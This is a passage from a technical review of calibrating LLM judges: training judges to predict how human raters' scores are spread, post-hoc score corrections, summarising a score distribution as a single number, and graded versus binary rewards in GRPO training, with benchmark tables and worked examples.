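| Fine-tuned on shares, with reasoning | 0.1033 | 0.1111 | 0.1033 | 0.1095 |
| Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 0.0893 | 0.1015 |
| Log reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 0.1192 | 0.1472 |

Training with the Brier reward gave the lowest error for both models. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number and leaves the judge unchanged, was a close second on Gemma, ahead of every other kind of training. It achieved 81% of Brier training's improvement over the raw token probabilities on Gemma and 68% on Qwen, so much of the gain from training was a correction for overconfidence.

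Training had a clearer advantage in changing which answer a judge prefers, which temperature scaling can't do. Brier training raised Gemma's agreement with the majority of Gemini's votes from 81% to 87%, and Qwen's from 74% to 86%.

Temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than Brier training on Gemma, 0.0827 against 0.0879. This difference is weak evidence of which judge is better, because Li and colleagues computed ECE against majority labels, which make an accurate judge look underconfident.

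Even the best judge had a typical error of about 28 percentage points in predicting the target shares (an average squared error of 0.0764). Some of this is sampling noise, because the target shares come from only ten votes. But a judge that predicted the true shares exactly would have an average squared error of at most 0.025, so sampling noise explains no more than a third of the total.

The larger number of prompts seems to explain much of the advantage of single labels. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen judge with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, it improved less than it did with 50,000 single labels. Spreading ten votes over ten pairs of answers gives a less precise share for each pair, but it trains the judge on more of the variety in the pairs it will later score. A developer with a fixed budget should spread the training labels widely. The test set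 still needs several ratings per item, because a single rating can't show how raters divide.

Li and colleagues suggest that the log reward did worse because its heavy penalties made training unstable. The Brier reward had no such advantage in the repeated forecasting runs by Turtel and colleagues, so the difference may be specific to Li and colleagues' set-up.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the untrained Qwen judge stated a probability, its verdict stayed the same after a swap in only 50% of cases, compared with 90% after Brier training. Li and colleagues trained on every pair in both orders, which probably explains much of the improvement.

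The evidence from human votes is more limited. On PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three human annotators each, the Brier-trained Gemma judge matched the majority in 73.2% of cases, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which give equal weight to each possible winner and to ties, were almost equal, at 0.622 and 0.618. This test checked only majority verdicts. In another test, human voters preferred one version of Gemma over another in 43.4% of 900 conversations, and the closest trained judge predicted 36.6%. A judge can predict such an average correctly and still misjudge how people divide over individual answers.

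### Corrections that leave the judge's weights alone

A developer can also keep the judge as it is and train a small correction. Human-Residual Steering, the method of Lyu and colleagues, changes the judge's internal state just before it would give a score:

h′ = h + αVa(x).

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer of the model has computed at that point. V holds a few directions, usually eight, along which the correction can move h, and a(x) sets how far h moves along each one for the answer x. A linear formula computes a(x) from h and the judge's original score logits. The judge's remaining layers then turn h′ into a new score distribution. Training adjusts V and the formula, using the ranked probability score for ordered ratings and cross-entropy for unordered categories. The developer chooses α, the correction's overall strength, using separate validation data.

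Lyu and colleagues first checked whether the correction could work in principle. They used each test item's human ratings to compute a suitable shift for that item, which cut the average distance between the judge's distribution and the human one from 0.565 to 0.179. This shows that a suitable shift usually exists, which is unsurprising with only three to six possible scores. In real use, the method has to predict the shift without seeing the ratings, which gives an average distance of 0.352.

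The following table compares this result with other corrections to the same judge, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over 14 benchmarks. Dirichlet calibration takes the logarithms of the judge's score probabilities, multiplies them by a fitted matrix, adds a fitted constant for each score and rescales. The fine-tuning row shows results from Lyu and colleagues' reconstruction of Chen and colleagues' method.

| Method | Numbers fitted per benchmark | Average distance from human ratings |
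|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 30 on a five-point scale | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | Up to 115,000 | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on shares | 10.1 million | 0.338 |

Dirichlet calibration achieved 83% of fine-tuning's improvement while using a tiny fraction of the parameters. Much of that gain probably comes from learning how often raters use each score. About 85% of the SummEval ratings for consistency are 5s. On that benchmark, the untrained judge's distance from the human ratings was 0.772. Temperature scaling, which can't change the most likely score, reduced it only to 0.622, while Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 0.209 and steering to 0.159. A judge can therefore come close to human ratings on average without predicting which answers people disagree about.

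Sampling noise also limits how low these distances can go, because most of the benchmarks have only about three raters per item. If an answer divides the population evenly between two scores, even a judge that reports this exactly will be 0.21 away, on average, from the ratings of three people. ChaosNLI has less of this noise because it has 100 raters per test item. The untrained judge's distance there was 0.371, compared with 0.214 after Dirichlet calibration, 0.198 after steering and 0.184 after fine-tuning. The training items for this benchmark had only five ratings each, so a judge can learn from much smaller panels to predict how a large group divides.

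Whether steering ranks above Dirichlet calibration depends on the measure. In one set of runs, steering had a smaller distance than Dirichlet calibration on 12 of 14 benchmarks, but a larger KL divergence on eight of them. Steering is sometimes slower than fine-tuning, taking 238 minutes on ChaosNLI compared with 111. It also requires access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used with judges available only through a commercial interface.

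For those judges, a developer can correct the scores themselves. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use quantile matching, which replaces a judge's score j with

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score at the same position. If 20% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 20% of human ratings are 2 or lower, the judge's 3 becomes a 2. The method is called streaming because it updates both sets of counts as each labelled example arrives. If the judge supplies a full distribution, the method converts each score the same way and keeps its probability.

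Subasic and colleagues tested 17 correction methods on five datasets with four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Quantile matching ranked first overall and cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. With 200 labelled examples, a method's error was typically only 5 to 6% above its best. The median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494, because the correction never reverses the order of two scores. Used as a reward, the corrected score would still favour the same answers.

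Quantile matching compares the histogram of all the judge's scores with the histogram of all human ratings, so it doesn't predict how raters will divide over a particular answer. If half of all human ratings are 1s and half are 5s, the histogram is the same whether people disagree about every answer or agree that half of the answers are terrible and half are excellent.

A regression model trained on a judge's output can change the order of answers if it uses more than the score. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) have an unchanged judge write a rationale and a first score, then train a regression model to predict the human score from both (*Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*). The preprint, *Quantitative LLM Judges* (2025), has versions for ratings and for comparisons. On four datasets, these models consistently beat the original judges on the measures they optimised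 and were competitive with fine-tuning. *SAJA* similarly has the judge fill in a fixed rubric in one call, then uses a small model to convert the results into a score.

These regressions mainly aim to improve the single score. A version that treats the ratings as classes also computes a probability for each rating, but a developer would have to compare those probabilities with how the raters actually split before using them as a distribution of human ratings.

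### Training for the mean

Some methods train the judge's token probabilities without trying to match the spread of ratings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use reinforcement learning to make a judge's numeric score more accurate. The judge first writes a reasoning trace. The reward for that trace is

−(ŷ − y)² + λ log p(y),

where y is the correct score according to the training data, p(y) is the probability the judge gives to it, and ŷ is the mean of the judge's token-based distribution. Like any squared error, the first term targets the mean of the ratings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that this same mean also maximises the Pearson correlation with the ratings, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

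The REAL paper criticizes ordinary reinforcement learning mainly because it gives a judge no credit for being close. If the correct score is 5 and only an exact match is rewarded, a score of 4 earns no more than a score of 1. Two reasoning traces that both end in a 5 also earn the same reward, even if the mean of the judge's score probabilities is 4.99 after one and 4.70 after the other. REAL gives these two traces different rewards. Its training improves the reasoning by favouring traces with higher rewards, and also corrects the score probabilities directly.

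On Mistral2-7B, REAL raised the average correlation on four benchmarks from 0.632 to 0.679, compared with 0.641 for exact-match rewards. Using squared error on the score the judge wrote, instead of on the mean of its token distribution, gave only 0.634. Using the distribution therefore improved training even though the goal was a single number. After training, averaging the means from ten traces instead of using one raised the correlation by 0.002.

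With λ at zero, REAL's reward depends only on the mean, so the judge isn't rewarded for reporting the spread accurately. The default setting, λ = 1, adds the logarithmic rule. If the labels came from randomly chosen raters, the judge would then do best by reporting the true distribution of ratings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the scores, so we don't know whether their judges' distributions match the spread of human ratings.

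### How much data a judge needs

A model may be able to predict ratings before anyone trains it to do so. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples and asked it to predict how GPT-5.4 would score Qwen's answers, from 0 to 9, on five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Its predictions agreed with GPT-5.4's scores well above chance, at between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks, where 1 means perfect agreement.

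They then drew out more of this ability with 160 training prompts. In one phase, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good answers and for accurate predictions of the scores. In the next, the model trained on its own answers with GPT-5.4's actual scores filled in, and only the score tokens contributed to the loss. After 15 rounds, agreement rose from 0.504 to 0.609 on WildBench, a set of realistic user requests. A more conventional method using about 31 times as many prompts reached 0.541. On AlpacaEval, another set of open-ended requests, agreement rose from 0.702 to 0.746, compared with 0.716 for the conventional method.

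Zhang, Shan and colleagues call this agreement "calibration", but it measures how close two predicted scores are to each other, not whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Training also takes more labelling than the figure of 160 suggests, because GPT-5.4 scores each of the several answers that the model writes for every prompt during reinforcement learning. If people supplied the scores, they would have to keep rating new answers throughout training.

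Experiments with human ratings also suggest that small corrections need little data. With 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three benchmarks Lyu and colleagues tried. Larger methods gain more from additional labels. On DynaSent, a dataset of sentences rated for sentiment, fine-tuning with 100 items had a slightly higher Brier loss than Dirichlet calibration (0.510 against 0.501), but with 1,000 items its loss was clearly lower (0.451 against 0.491). Both methods also used a full validation set, so the total number of labels was higher.

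*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a simple rescaling of trained judges' scores to human ratings and found that the rescaling made the scores worse when it was fitted on fewer than about 40 to 80 rated items. For a judge built on Gemma 3, rescaling never helped.

### Whose ratings the judge learns

A trained judge predicts the ratings of the people or models that labeled its training data, weighted by how many labels each group supplied. Suppose 20% of experts and 80% of other users would approve of an answer. A judge trained on equal numbers of ratings from both groups should report 50%. The correct figure for a panel of four-fifths experts and one-fifth other users is 32%, but a developer can't calculate that from the 50% alone. A developer who records each rater's group can include it in the training prompt, so the judge learns a separate prediction for each group.

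Labels from AI models carry a further risk, because AI judges may agree with each other on scores that people wouldn't give. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small AI judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. A judge trained and tested on AI labels could therefore look accurate while predicting human ratings poorly. Li and colleagues' Brier-trained Gemma judge matched 87% of Gemini's majority verdicts and 73% of the human ones on PandaLM. The two tests used different questions, so the drop may have other causes as well.

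Human ratings can be misleading too. Lyu and colleagues found that in 807 of SummEval's 1,600 records, the five crowd workers' ratings were copies of one another. The crowd's average ratings barely correlated with the experts', so Lyu and colleagues used only the experts. Chen and colleagues describe the SummEval ratings as coming from both groups. If the crowd ratings went into their training shares, their judge learned to reproduce some of this noise. Data cleaning can also remove the disagreement a judge is supposed to learn. The published development and test files for DynaSent's second round contain only sentences on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so a judge trained on them would learn that people rarely differ.

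Corrections often work much worse on new tasks and raters. Lyu and colleagues trained each method on one benchmark and applied it to others with the same five-point scale. The table shows the average ranked probability score, where lower is better.

| Method | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 |
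| Fine-tuning on shares | 0.450 | 0.786 |

The untrained judge scored 1.096, so all three methods still helped on average. Dirichlet calibration, the weakest method on its own benchmark, transferred best. Steering learned from fluency ratings worked almost perfectly for consistency ratings of the same summaries, probably because raters gave both qualities a 5 about 85% of the time. Steering learned from chatbot conversations made the judge worse at predicting several of the summary ratings.

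These tests changed the task and the raters together, so they can't show how much of the loss came from each. To find out, a developer would need ratings of the same answers from two groups, with several raters in each. The same data would show whether a judge trained on one group's ratings can predict the other's.

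## Turning a distribution into one score: mean, mode and alternatives

GRPO needs one number for each answer, so a developer with a judge's score distribution has to reduce it to a single score. The judge's written score at temperature zero amounts to the mode, the most probable score. The main alternative is the mean, which can rank two answers in the opposite order.

### Six summaries that disagree

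Suppose a judge gives answer X a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1. It gives answer Y a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4.

| Summary | Definition | X | Y | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The most probable score | 4 | 3 | X |
| Median | The lowest score with at least half of the probability at or below it | 4 | 3 | X |
| Mean | Each score times its probability, added up | 2.65 | 3.10 | Y |
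| Tenth percentile | The lowest score with at least 10% of the probability at or below it | 1 | 3 | Y |
| Risk-averse mean | The mean minus the downside deviation | 1.54 | 3.01 | Y |
| Probability of superiority | The chance of outscoring the other answer, minus the chance of the reverse | +0.045 | −0.045 | X |

The downside deviation counts only scores below the mean:

downside deviation = √(Σ p_k × max(0, mean − k)²).

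For X, only the score of 1 is below the mean, so the downside deviation is √(0.45 × 1.65²) = 1.11. Subtracting the ordinary standard deviation instead can give absurd results. An answer with a 90% chance of a 1 and a 10% chance of a 5 has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so it gets 0.2. An answer certain to get a 1 has no deviation to subtract, so it gets 1.0 and ranks higher, although it can never do better than the first answer. With the downside deviation, the first answer gets 1.02 and stays ahead.

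The mode and the median can change abruptly. If X's chance of getting a 4 fell from 55% to 49%, both would drop from 4 to 1, while the mean would fall only from 2.65 to 2.47. On a five-point scale, the mode, the median and any other percentile can also take only five values, so they produce many ties.

The probability of superiority compares one score drawn independently for each answer. X wins if it gets a 4 and Y gets a 3, which has probability 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495. Y wins whenever X gets a 1, which has probability 0.45. The difference is 0.045 in favour of X.

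This measure compares answers two at a time, and the results can form a cycle. For example, a third answer, Z, might have a 55% chance of a 2 and a 45% chance of a 5. X then beats Y by 0.045, Y beats Z by 0.10, and Z beats X by 0.395. A developer could score each answer by its average margin over the rest of its group, which ranks Z first, Y second and X last. Without Z, however, X would rank above Y, so an answer's rank depends on which other answers the policy wrote.

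### Why the mean usually beats the mode

Wang and colleagues compared these ways of reading a judge's token-based distribution by how often each picked the answer labeled as better in the benchmark. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases across different judges, datasets and prompt formats. When judges scored one answer at a time on RewardBench without explaining first, switching from the mode to the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

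Ties explain most of the gap. On a 9-point scale, the two answers had the same mode in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. Their means almost always differ, so comparing means ranks these pairs too. If a tie counts as half right and using the mean changes no other rankings, gains of this size would require the better answer to have the higher mean in about 74% of GPT-4o's ties and 70% of Llama's. The probabilities behind a tied score would then contain considerable information about which answer is better.

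Wang and colleagues report that risk-averse summaries often helped, but improved little on the plain mean. The judges tested included GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-2-7B. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the scores, so the results show which summary ranks finished answers best, but not which is hardest for a policy to exploit.

A longer scale also breaks ties, without requiring access to probabilities. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* gives figures for five-point and ten-point scales, using pairs in which GPT-4 had picked a winner. The last column below assumes a coin toss settles each tie.

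| Judge and scale | Winner scored higher | Tie | Winner scored lower | Accuracy with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 75% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51% |

The longer scale halved InternLM's ties but didn't make it more accurate, because its new verdicts were wrong about as often as they were right.

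The same preprint tested three scores that don't depend on the judge's written number: the mean of the token-based distribution, the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether the answer is good, and the output of a probe trained on the judge's activations. On pairs of answers, the mean and the yes-probability matched or beat a written ten-point score, with average accuracy up to 5 percentage points higher. Coin tosses settled ties between written scores, so this is a fair comparison of how well each method ranks answers.

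The mean had less of an advantage in matching ratings of single answers. For strong judges, both the mean and the written ten-point score correlated at about 0.6 with the reference ratings, which came from people or GPT-4. The yes-probability did much worse because most of its values were close to 0 or 1. A score like this can rank two answers correctly but still be a poor measure of how much better one is.

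The mean also depends on usable token probabilities. Prometheus-2-7B failed completely when asked to answer with only a number or only yes or no, because it didn't follow those instructions. Qwen3 14B's mean was less accurate than a probe on the same model, which suggests that the model had information about quality that its score tokens did not reflect.

### What the mean leaves out

*TrustJudge* argues against the mode by proving that two distributions can have the same mode but different entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), and that the mean can tell such a pair apart. For instance, a judge that puts 100% probability on a score of 4 and a judge that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 1 both have a mode of 4, but their means are 4.0 and 2.8.

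The same objection applies to the mean. A training method that receives only the mean treats answer A, with all 3s, the same as answer B, with half 1s and half 5s.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, give a similar example on a three-point scale and work out when the loss matters. With only two possible scores, the mean determines the whole distribution, so a yes/no judge loses nothing by reporting one probability. With three or more, different distributions can share a mean. Knowing the full distribution then improves the best possible prediction of the human score by

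average of Var(best prediction from the full distribution | mean),

measured in squared error. In words, take all the answers with the same judge mean and ask how much their expected human scores vary with the shape of the distribution. If answers with a judge mean of 3 get the same average human score whether the judge's distribution is narrow or wide, the shape adds nothing to the prediction.

Taking the mean also treats every step on the scale as equal in size. A rubric usually establishes only that a 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, not that the two improvements are equally large. Wang and colleagues point out that summaries based on averages rely on this assumption, while the other summaries give the same ranking however the scores are renumbered, as long as their order is kept.

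Whether Y has a higher mean than X depends on the value assigned to each score. The mean is higher for X if moving from a 3 to a 4 is worth more than moving from a 1 to a 3, which could be the case if only answers rated 4 or higher are good enough to publish. For example, if the developer values scores of 1 to 5 at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, X has an average value of 3.3 and Y has 2.4.

A developer who has the distribution can therefore assign a value to each score before averaging. Suppose a 1 means a serious safety failure, and the developer counts it as −5 while leaving the other scores unchanged. B's average falls from 3 to 0, while A's stays at 3. Nobody could make this correction from the means alone, because they don't show how much probability is on a 1. Pessimistic rewards penalise uncertainty more generally, but assigning values directly lets the developer decide what each outcome is worth.

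### How much comes from finer scores

*TrustJudge* measures how often a judge contradicts itself. The judge scores two answers separately and then compares them directly. It contradicts itself if the scores and the comparison disagree, including when the scores are tied but the judge picks a winner in the comparison. *TrustJudge* combines a 100-point scale with the mean of the token-based distribution, and also tests each change separately.

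| Judge | Written score, 5 points | Mean, 5 points | Written score, 100 points | Mean, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

For two of the three judges, the longer scale alone reduced conflicts more than the mean did. Adding the mean to the longer scale reduced conflicts by another 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points. Much of the mean's benefit is therefore the same as that of a finer scale, as expected when tied scores count as conflicts.

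The text describes the method as converting the judge's probabilities to logits first, but the printed formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. Anyone who used the formula as printed would only get means between 2.5 and 3.5 on a five-point scale. Dividing the score probabilities by their total avoids the problem.

*TrustJudge* also includes a small training experiment with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, here chosen using the judge's scores. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with a fixed set of reference answers to 805 questions. After adjustment for answer length, Llama-3.1-8B won 20.5% of comparisons when trained using 100-point means and 19.1% when trained using written five-point scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 18.5% and 16.8%. The gains are modest, and they can't be credited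 to the scale or the use of means alone because the experiment changed both.

### Combining several judges before taking the mean

If a developer has several judges, they can average the judges' means or combine the full distributions and take the mean at the end. Liu and colleagues do the latter with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Their method multiplies the judges' probabilities for each score, after raising each to a power that reflects the judge's weight:

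q(k) ∝ exp[(1/T) × Σ_j w_j log p_j(k)].

Here p_j(k) is judge j's probability for score k, w_j is the judge's weight, and T is a temperature that sharpens the result when T is below 1. A small neural network sets the weights separately for each answer. Liu and colleagues train the network so that the mean of the combined distribution matches human scores.

Averaging the judges' means can give a very different score from combining their distributions and then taking the mean. Suppose one judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, and another splits evenly between 3 and 5. Their means are 3 and 4, which average 3.5. With equal weights, the combined distribution puts almost all its probability on 5, the only score that both judges give substantial probability, so its mean is close to 5. This is sensible if the judges have independent evidence about one true score. However, one bad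 judge can ruin the result by giving the correct score a probability near zero, which can nearly eliminate that score from the combined distribution.

On ten combinations of dataset and scale, the method's average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383. Combining the distributions with equal weights gave 0.304, below the 0.341 of the best single judge for each combination. The gain therefore depended on learning how much to trust each judge, since keeping the full distributions was not enough. The advantage over the best single judge was uncertain in these ten tests but clearer after Liu and colleagues added six more, averaging 0.039 across all sixteen.

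The failures were also large. When the judges rated translations from 1 to 5, the combined score had a correlation of 0.038, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. Retraining with only the two most useful judges raised the correlation to 0.165. Adding more judges has limited value because they tend to make the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.78.

### Counting votes when ties are possible

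Judges that reason before scoring produce very narrow token-based distributions, so a developer may instead run such a judge several times and count its verdicts. Majority vote takes the mode of this sampled distribution, which treats a 5-to-4 split the same as a 9-to-0 one. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human verdicts to learn how to interpret each pattern of votes.

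Their method computes two numbers from the votes on a pair of answers:

a = ½ log[(votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1)],

t = log[(ties + 1) / (runs + 1)].

The method then gives "A is better" a weight of exp(βa), "B is better" a weight of exp(−βa), and "tie" a weight of exp(η + γt). Dividing each weight by their total gives three probabilities. Dadkhahi and colleagues choose β, η and γ to minimise the ranked probability score on the labelled pairs. The method's verdict is the median of the three-way distribution, which has the lowest expected error when mistaking a win for a tie counts as an error of 1 and mistaking it for a loss counts as 2.

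For example, if β is set to 2 and the tie weight comes out at 1, a 5-to-4 vote for A gives A a 40% chance of being better, a tie 33% and B 27%. The expected error is 0.88 for choosing A and 0.67 for choosing a tie, so the method declares a tie even though A has the highest probability. After a 9-to-0 vote, A's chance is 90%, and the method chooses A.

The table below shows how often each method matched the correct verdict with 12 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three tasks come from RewardBench 2.

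| Task | Pairs that are really ties | Majority vote | Fitted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 53% | 42% | 57% |
| Maths | 50% | 64% | 72% |
| Ties | 72% | 84% | 92% |
| Chinese-to-English translation | 18% | 54% | 61% |
| English-to-German translation | 24% | 47% | 52% |

Much of the improvement comes from correcting how often the judge declares a tie. Majority vote produced far too few ties on the factuality task (about 6% of pairs) and far too many on Chinese-to-English translation (about 49%). Small differences in prompt wording also change the tie rate, which was 12%, 21% and 38% for three versions of one prompt with the same judge. The fitted method needs only about 60 to 80 labelled pairs to correct the tie rate, but corrections learned on translation usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa.

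Dadkhahi and colleagues compared their method with several kinds of voting, but not with a fitted cutoff on the average vote, so their results don't show how much the full vote counts add to the mean. If a vote for A counts as +1, a vote for B as −1 and a tie as 0, a 5-to-4 vote averages 0.11 and a 9-to-0 vote averages 1. A cutoff on the average could therefore also treat the first as a tie and the second as a win. The full counts matter in a case such as one vote for A and eight ties, which also averages 0.11 but is much stronger evidence of a tie than a 5-to-4 split.

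### Testing whether the spread helps

Liu and colleagues come closest to separating the value of finer scores from the value of the spread. They trained their combining method on different amounts of information from each judge and measured the average rank correlation between its scores and human scores on the original ten tests.

| Information from each judge | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Mode | 0.263 |
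| Mean | 0.310 |
| Mode and mean | 0.367 |
| Mode, mean and further summaries, such as entropy | 0.378 |

Adding explicit measures of spread improved the correlation by only about 0.01, and the evidence for that gain was weak (p = 0.08). However, the mode and mean together already contain some information about the distribution's shape. If X has a mode of 4 and a mean of 2.65, much of its probability must be on low scores. Some of the improvement from 0.310 to 0.367 may therefore come from this information.

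These benchmarks could also miss the benefit of detecting that an answer divides raters. If raters compare A with B, the half who would give B a 5 should prefer B, and the half who would give it a 1 should prefer A. No summary of the judge's distribution can predict a random rater's choice better than chance, so detecting the disagreement over B doesn't improve pairwise accuracy. It doesn't improve results on tests against an average human score either, because both answers average 3.

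A better test would collect many human ratings for answers that have nearly the same judge mean but different spreads. If the answers with wider spreads get lower average human ratings, the spread can improve the reward even for a developer who cares only about the average. If they get the same average human ratings but more 1s, the spread is useful only to a developer who considers a 1 worse than its numerical value suggests, or to a reviewer looking for answers that some people will reject.

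## Graded and binary rewards in reinforcement learning

In most of the tests so far, judges scored finished answers. In training, a judge's scores affect the policy only through the updates they cause, and if the policy is trained to maximise its average reward, only the mean of a score distribution should matter. The developer still has to choose between a graded reward, such as a mean score or a probability, and a binary one, such as pass or fail.

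### Why the mean should be enough

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. For each answer y, such a method works out which change in the policy's parameters would make y more likely. Call this direction g(y). The update moves the parameters along g(y) by an amount proportional to the reward. If the reward R is random, for instance because one randomly chosen rater supplies it, the average update is

E[R × g(y)] = E[m(y) × g(y)],

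where m(y) is the mean reward for answer y. This works because g(y) doesn't depend on which rater scores the answer. For answer B, whose ratings split evenly between 1 and 5, the update is g(B) half of the time and 5g(B) the other half. The average is 3g(B), which is also the update for an answer that always gets a 3.

Using the mean as the reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and it makes single updates less noisy. For each parameter,

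variance of R × g = variance of m × g + average of Var(R | y) × g²,

and the last term disappears when the reward is the mean. The KL penalty doesn't affect the argument, because it depends only on the policy and the reference model.

Such a learner is risk-neutral because only the average affects what it learns. This holds even if the developer gives the scores unequal values, such as −5 for a safety failure, because learning then depends only on the mean of those values.

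The noise can be large. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built a reward model that draws random rewards for an answer instead of computing one fixed number. One version's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.5% with a single draw per answer to 65.6% with the mean of 32 draws. A second version, trained on preference pairs, gained much less, from 64.4% to 65.7%.

### Where the argument fails

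The argument requires the true mean. Suppose raters would give an answer 2.8 on average, but the judge's mean is 3.4. Averaging a hundred runs of the judge gives a very precise estimate of 3.4, but the reward is still 0.6 too high on every update. One rating from a randomly chosen person is far noisier, but its errors cancel over many updates. A developer who replaces human ratings with a judge's mean therefore reduces noise but adds bias, which becomes a worse choice the longer training runs. GRPO removes errors that raise the score of every answer in a group by the same amount, but not errors that favour some answers over others, such as a preference for long ones.

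The argument also fails under GRPO, because GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the same random scores. This division can make training favour an answer with a lower mean, just as it can make training favour an overconfident forecast. Suppose GRPO compares answers X and Y from the previous section, with means of 2.65 and 3.10, in a group of two, using one random score for each. The higher score gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, whatever the gap, so X's average advantage is its probability of superiority, +0.045, and training favours X despite its lower mean.

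Without division by the standard deviation, X's average advantage would be −0.225, and training would favour Y, though noisily. If the rewards are the mean scores, Y's advantage is +1 every time. In larger groups, one answer's sampled score has less influence on the standard deviation, so the distortion is usually smaller.

### A group of eight

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a harmful request, and a safety judge gives the probability that each answer is harmful. A binary reward is 1 if an answer's harm probability is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while a graded reward is 1 minus the harm probability.

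| Harm probability | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | +0.80 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | +0.72 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | +0.30 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.14 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | −2.37 |

The policy learns nothing from this group with the binary reward. With the graded reward (mean 0.884, standard deviation 0.120), the update strongly discourages the last answer and mildly discourages the seventh.

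Mytsyk and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive factor leaves the advantages unchanged, so the absolute size of the differences doesn't matter. If every harm probability in the table were a tenth as large, the last answer would have a 4% chance of being harmful and would still get an advantage of −2.37. This is useful when small differences in the judge's probabilities are real, but it also means that GRPO amplifies differences that are only noise.

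A binary reward can also be a random draw. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the judge generates "True" or "False" for a criterion and the answer earns the criterion's weight if the verdict is "True". If a judge flagged the eight answers at random with the probabilities above, their average rewards would equal the graded ones. But 34% of the time it would flag none of them, and the group would provide no signal. Another 26% of the time it would flag at least one of the first seven but not the last, most suspect answer, which would then get a positive advantage. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces this noise, but it can't recover the information that a fixed cutoff at 0.5 discards, because the cutoff gives the same result on every run.

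### The same judge with two rewards

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in actual training, using the decision-only judge JEV. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the total, borderline prompts 30% and ordinary instructions 30%.

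For harmful prompts, the graded reward was 1 minus JEV's probability that the response was harmful. The binary reward applied a cutoff at 0.5, as in the worked example. For all other prompts, both rewards were 1 minus JEV's probability that the response was a refusal. Lee and colleagues tried the binary reward only on Llama, with two random seeds.

For a yes/no question, the graded reward is the mean of the judge's distribution and the binary reward is its mode. The experiment therefore can't show whether a distribution's spread adds useful information beyond its mean.

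The first difference was that the graded reward gave the policy a training signal in three to four times as many groups. A group gives no signal when all eight responses to a prompt receive the same reward. On harmful prompts, this happened in 92% of groups with the binary reward, compared with 75% for one seed and 70% for the other with the graded reward. Ties remained common probably because the policy refused many harmful requests in all eight responses, and JEV's rounded probabilities were then identical.

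In groups where the binary reward gave a signal, its standard deviation was 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the graded reward. Lee and colleagues also describe the binary signal as oversized for this reason, but their training divides rewards by this standard deviation, which removes the difference in size before the policy is updated.

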